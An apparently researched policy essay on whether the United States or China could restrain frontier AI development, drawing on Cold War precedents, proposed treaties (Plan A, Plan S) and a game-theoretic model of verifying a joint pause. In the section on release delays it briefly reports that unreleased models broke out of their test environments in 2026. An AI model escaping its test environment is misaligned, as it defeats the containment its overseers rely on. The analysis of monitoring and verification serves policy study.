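The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that restraint often failed because governments offered it in the wrong way. He told a Harvard student group in October 1961 that every Cold War move "induces a corresponding military reaction", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He argued that if the two powers answered threats so quickly, they might also answer conciliatory steps, which would reverse the security dilemma. His timing was bad, because the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb two weeks later.

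Osgood set out his strategy in a 1962 book and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six rules, which in plainer words are:

1. Take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
2. Vary the steps, so that they include trade or science, for example, as well as weapons.
3. Don't let the rival predict a step before the announcement.
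4. Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice a trick.
5. Announce each step publicly before taking it, and invite the rival to respond.
6. Continue for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond or tension rises elsewhere.

Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step in Osgood's strategy should be small and reversible enough to keep the country safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. According to Russia Matters, Osgood wanted a "measured response" if the adversary did something warlike. The response should be firm enough to show that the strategy wasn't a sign of weakness, but not so harsh that it ended the experiment.

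*Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, adds that a first step must not be so extensive that the other side can't reciprocate. This is a problem for complete withdrawal from AI development, which would use up most of what a nation had to offer at once and leave it little to trade for a matching step.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. He also said that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's announcement, the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning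 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy risked very little when he suspended atmospheric tests in June 1963. He could resume if anyone else tested, and American monitors would notice a Soviet explosion. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the year before, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, allowed both sides to continue underground. Critics complained that the two sides signed it only because of this loophole, and that it made underground testing respectable.

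It isn't clear that Osgood deserves the credit. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he first heard of GRIT many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may have mattered more, and some observers quoted in the University of Groningen's *Efforts Toward World Peace* thought it did. Most likely the crisis made both leaders want an agreement and the speech gave them a convenient way to start.

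According to Bunn, the thaw brought not only the treaty but also cuts in defence budgets, in the production of fissile material for weapons and in the number of troops in Central Europe. But progress had begun to stall by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and officials worried that public hopes were rising too high. Khrushchev had also begun to propose steps of his own, which Washington had to match or look insincere. Kennedy's experiment therefore broke Osgood's sixth rule, partly because Khrushchev had responded so readily.

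### Gorbachev's halt and the withdrawals of 1991

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev followed the sixth rule more faithfully but got less in return. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said the halt would last only until the end of the year unless the United States joined. The Reagan administration kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times and in 1986 let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

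His halt is the best counterexample to the idea that a sincere, public and patient first step will bring a matching one. It probably did the Soviet Union little harm, since the country still had thousands of tested warheads. It also showed that a closed state could let foreigners check a promise on its own territory.

The next big American step got a much better response. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which have short ranges and are meant for the battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two governments negotiated no treaty and gained no right to inspect each other's warheads.

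Russia Matters counts this as a second success for Osgood's approach. The announcements did fit his fifth rule, but the two governments had an unusually strong common interest. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow mainly feared losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union fell apart. Washington had much the same fear, and the weapons Gorbachev was giving up had become a danger to his own country.

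This may be the most encouraging precedent for AI, because losing control of an AI would also endanger its owner. If Chinese and American leaders came to see their most advanced models as a danger to their own countries, a first step by either might be reciprocated quickly. Even then, each would probably keep something back. The Americans stored some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles and didn't decide to retire them until 2010.

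### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had secretly made six bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to dismantle them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme only in 1993, after the bombs were gone. International inspectors then checked the records and sites.

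Osgood's theory doesn't explain South Africa's disarmament, because other states didn't know about it and so couldn't have reciprocated. South Africa disarmed because the threats it had feared were disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the war over Namibia had ended, and Soviet support for South Africa's enemies was fading. The white government may also have been reluctant to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. The United States and China are in the opposite position, since each increasingly regards the other as its main rival.

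### Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty a model for AI?

Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, proposed in 2026 that the world adopt an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs for the time being.

The Free Beacon replied that the treaty hadn't worked. Four more countries have acquired the bomb since it began, and South Korea and Japan are openly discussing nuclear weapons. It argued that American allies mostly didn't build their own because the United States promised to defend them, and that Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain.

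As the sceptics say, a treaty can't stop a determined state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. But four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is far better than Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American protection doesn't explain South Africa's decision to give up its weapons, because South Africa had no American guarantee. The treaty and the guarantees probably supported each other, since a country can do without the bomb more easily if inspectors are watching its neighbours.

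But the treaty is a poor guide for a nation thinking of stopping AI development alone. It mainly restricts countries that don't yet have the weapon, so an AI version might let the United States and China keep their frontier models while stopping everyone else from building them. Such a treaty would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can measure the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. The Free Beacon notes that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites.

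### How similar is AI?

The states that restrained themselves were usually well protected, and what they gave up was often of limited use to them.

| Case | Did the state keep a nuclear deterrent? | What did it give up? | Could others detect cheating? | Did the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 (Truman refused) | Yes | A far more powerful bomb | Tests, but not research | Probably wouldn't have |
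| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes | New test results | Tests, but not preparations | Yes, until the Soviet Union resumed |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Weapons of doubtful use | Hardly | Publicly, but not in secret |
| American atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Little, as underground tests continued | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Yes | New test results | Yes | No |
| American tactical weapons, 1991 | Yes | Weapons that had become a liability | Only partly | Mostly |
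| South African bombs, 1989 | No | Its whole arsenal, as threats faded | Only afterwards | It had no nuclear rival nearby |

Of these conditions, having a deterrent is the one that stopping AI development meets best. The United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons if they stopped. If James Fearon is right about deterrence, those weapons would still protect them from conquest, though not from cyberattacks or lost business. Most other countries have no such deterrent.

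The weapons and tests that states gave up alone had limited value, and frontier AI doesn't fit that pattern. Generals had little use for germ weapons, and no company made money from atmospheric tests. A nation that stopped frontier AI development would give up a technology that its armed forces, businesses and scientists all want. The closest comparison is the hydrogen bomb, the one case in which the president refused, even though scientists were asking him to give up a weapon with no foreseen civilian use.

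It is harder to say whether a rival could hide its AI work. Large data centres are visible from above, so AI is easier to monitor than germ research, which needs only laboratories. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is training, and a new algorithm is far harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. Monitors would have to spot preparations as well as results, or a state could restart with months of advantage, as Khrushchev did with nuclear testing in 1961.

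AI can also be deployed faster than bombs. York could dismiss a few months' delay because the Soviet Union would have needed years to get from its first successful test to an arsenal. But a company can run thousands of copies of a new model almost as soon as training ends. At least for software, a nation that stopped and then saw its rival pull ahead would therefore have less time to restart than the United States would have had in 1953.

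There are only seven cases, and most involve the same two superpowers, so they aren't enough to calculate a meaningful success rate. They are better evidence for small, public and reversible steps than for a complete halt, which Osgood wouldn't have recommended as a first step.

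## Can a nation restrain itself without giving up its position?

A leading nation has many options between racing and stopping. It can keep finished models off the market for longer, limit the computing power its companies use for research, or pause briefly while it invites its rival to join. ChinaTalk examined the first two options in December 2026 and concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. It argued that this strengthens the case for regulating American companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

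### Holding finished models back

In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before they release it. Chinese companies learn a lot from released models, so a delay also leaves them less to copy. Suppose distillation and other ways of learning from American models are worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies hold every model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

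At first the delay would make China look stronger. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so the best American models on sale would soon be only a month or so ahead of them, and customers might conclude that China had caught up. But Chinese companies would then have very little left to distil, while the unreleased American models kept improving. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or perhaps even widen.

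A release delay doesn't make the laboratories themselves safer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were unreleased. A longer wait before release wouldn't have prevented those escapes, and it wouldn't stop engineers from using a new model to build the next one. Release delays therefore defend well against misuse and copying, but poorly against loss of control.

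### Limiting what goes into research

ChinaTalk's other scenario restricts what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The United States would lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company can give up a large share of its compute and fall back only a few months. The Institute for Progress estimates that a doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. If American companies halved the compute behind their new models, they would lose about three months of their lead. If they cut it to a quarter, they would lose six and a half months, most of the nine-month lead that ChinaTalk considers likely.

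It matters a great deal which input the government or company restricts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time Anthropic's recent measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model can help with AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
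| 60- to 90-day wait, which Dario Amodei wants Congress to require | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over research. The longer version also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay, but the postponement still seems to gain much less time than the 14-day wait, which is a third as long.

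Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than adopt the test Amodei favours. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips. Amodei's test would block a model that passes a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, so somebody would have to judge whether the safety work is good enough. Lifland expects such judgments to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature.

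### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead, and Washington to enlarge that lead by tightening chip controls and preventing distillation. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. And the controls might extend the lead only slightly. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to a 12-month catch-up time.

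A bigger problem is that nobody has decided how large a lead is large enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, the answer was "the larger, the better". In that case, no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down. One way to enlarge the lead is to advance American AI faster, including by letting AI improve itself, which is the process that pacing is meant to slow. A government that intended to slow down could avoid this problem by stating in advance how large a lead it needed and using any lead beyond that for safety work.

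### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government has already restrained its own industry during the race, though not to slow it down. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off all users because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

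Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for future releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first major case of the United States using export controls against AI models rather than chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

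The episode shows that Washington can take a frontier model off the market within hours, without China taking a matching step. It is much weaker evidence of what a nation loses through restraint, because the models were unavailable for only 19 days and the order restricted access rather than training. The order could still have slowed Anthropic's research, since foreign staff lost access too. The government didn't regard any of this as weakening the US position. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the review had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

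China has done something similar for longer. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Most of the tests companies must now run concern political and social content. Beijing was evidently willing to delay its companies when it saw a threat to its control of information, although those companies were further from the frontier then and had less to lose.

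### A pause as an opening bid

A pause can also be the first move in a negotiation. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would also try to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

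Plan B looks a lot like Amodei's main proposal, which is to pace development within the American lead. The second part of Amodei's essay says little about international coordination, and Lifland infers from this that Amodei thinks the right domestic choices could make the danger very small. Lifland thinks achieving that would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland's reading may exaggerate their disagreement, since Amodei's September essay proposed agreements with authoritarian governments as a third step.

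The underlying dispute is about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If a year of extra safety work were enough, the United States might get most of that year by slowing down carefully without giving up its lead. Lifland doubts that researchers will find a reliable method within even a year or two, including with help from AI. If he is right, a domestic slowdown can reduce the risk but can't make it very small, and the United States needs China's cooperation however well it manages its own companies.

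If the United States paused as a bargaining move, a rival that expected to catch up within six to 13 months would have a reason to drag out the talks. The nuclear powers began negotiating a test ban in 1958 and signed one only in 1963. An American pause would therefore need a deadline, and China would have to believe that the United States would resume development once it passed. Donald Trump's record makes that threat credible, but he is unlikely to offer a pause.

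### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project describes two agreements. In Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

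Plan S is Lifland's name for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would stop AI development much earlier and perhaps for decades. The main limits apply to the number of calculations that a company uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a company needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
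- Below 10²² operations, anybody can train a model without permission.

People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead an executive council that other powerful states could join. Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

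The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which its authors admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² and could escape monitoring. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single discovery could also reduce the computation needed by as much as several years of normal progress would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth.

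Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. This makes Plan S less utopian than it first appears, but it also means the early stages would do little to slow anyone down.

### Would Beijing accept second place?

A mutual slowdown could leave China behind for as long as it lasted. The Chinese experts quoted by Qi see talk of slowing down as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, gives a less ideological reason for China to refuse. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and can connect new data centres to the grid without a political fight. Accepting a ceiling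 now would limit China just as these advantages were becoming important.

Plan S would only partly solve this problem. Its training limits are the same for both countries, but the United States would keep the better existing models.

Salib and Goldstein agree that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China, and to give that up in exchange for a pacing deal that binds both countries. The threat would make refusing a deal worse for China, even if the deal became no more attractive.

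Such a threat could easily fail. China can answer new restrictions by withholding rare earths, and a trade war would make it harder to cooperate on inspections. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that tariffs have been a poor means of coercion because the two countries' commercial ties are too entrenched. It finds cooperation on AI more promising, since only about two dozen laboratories across both countries work at the frontier and governments can still shape the rules they follow. But these are reasons to negotiate soon rather than to make threats.

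Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, because the Communist Party seeks power. A large American lead would make it harder for China to win by refusing to cooperate, but it would also give China more reason to resent any agreement that froze the two countries' relative positions.

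### The price of keeping both sides honest

An agreement allows a much longer pause than either country could risk alone. In Gan's main simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 per cent after a pause by the leader alone. The leader can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken, but a longer joint pause is possible and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. On Gan's harsher assumption, that the danger lasts until both countries finish, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

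Gan's agreement game asks whether both countries would keep such a pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide whether to pause or secretly continue. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

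Gan values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that cheats by advancing while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

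Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring changes it as follows.

1. If a country cheats and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.
2. The discovery has to come before the cheat draws level with the leader's paused models. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months. A 32 per cent chance of catching it within 12 months requires monitoring that produces 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.
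3. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly discovery rate, so neither country would pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
4. At that maximum rate, it takes 6.9 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of discovery. The agreement is therefore worth keeping only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

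### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips to do it with, so it catches up faster even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
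|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, but the catch-up time reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to prevent cheating exceeds the agreement's value, and both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0.

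The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it means that the agreement never starts. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. Negotiators could extend cooperation to month 25.5 by making both countries do equal amounts of safety research, which makes the pause more valuable. They could also prevent the breakdown, which growing compute causes, by freezing the stock of chips, but both countries would lose a lot of ordinary business.

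China's objection to second place also affects how long an agreement would last. If the leader expected 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent it would last less than three months. A technical lead therefore helps an agreement by giving the leader time to respond, but harms it if the leader also demands more than half of the benefits.

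Gan's threshold for deterrence, a 32 per cent chance of discovery, is also low, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared a decisive strategic advantage might accept no more than a 10 per cent chance that cheating would succeed. At the start of the pause, that would require a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so real governments might pay much more. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

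### What inspectors could check today

Large training runs would be the easiest for inspectors to check, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. Counting only new chips wouldn't be enough, since a secret project could use old ones and neither country would trust the other to declare them all. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

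At those sites, inspectors would first have to find out whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Remote checks aren't ready to do this. Owners could probably get around them, for example by refusing to update the chips' software, so inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might eventually replace some of the visits.

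Research is much harder to monitor, because a new algorithm can exist in one person's head. The draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and on the small number of people who can do this work, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the agreement allowed, since such methods would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

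Each of these checks could also expose secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can see what a cluster of chips is doing may also see military work, learn how to steal a model, or discover which buildings an enemy should attack.

Gan's game leaves out this danger, but its payoffs suggest how much the danger could matter. At the start of the pause, each country's payoff from cooperating, net of monitoring costs, is 0.64 higher than its payoff from racing. By month 12 the difference is only 0.30. If the security loss from letting inspectors in lowered each country's payoff from cooperating by 0.30, the agreement would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. A loss above 0.64 would prevent it from starting.

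Delay also makes verification harder. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once companies had trained a model that could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how companies trained new ones. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successors without human help, but might be able to soon.
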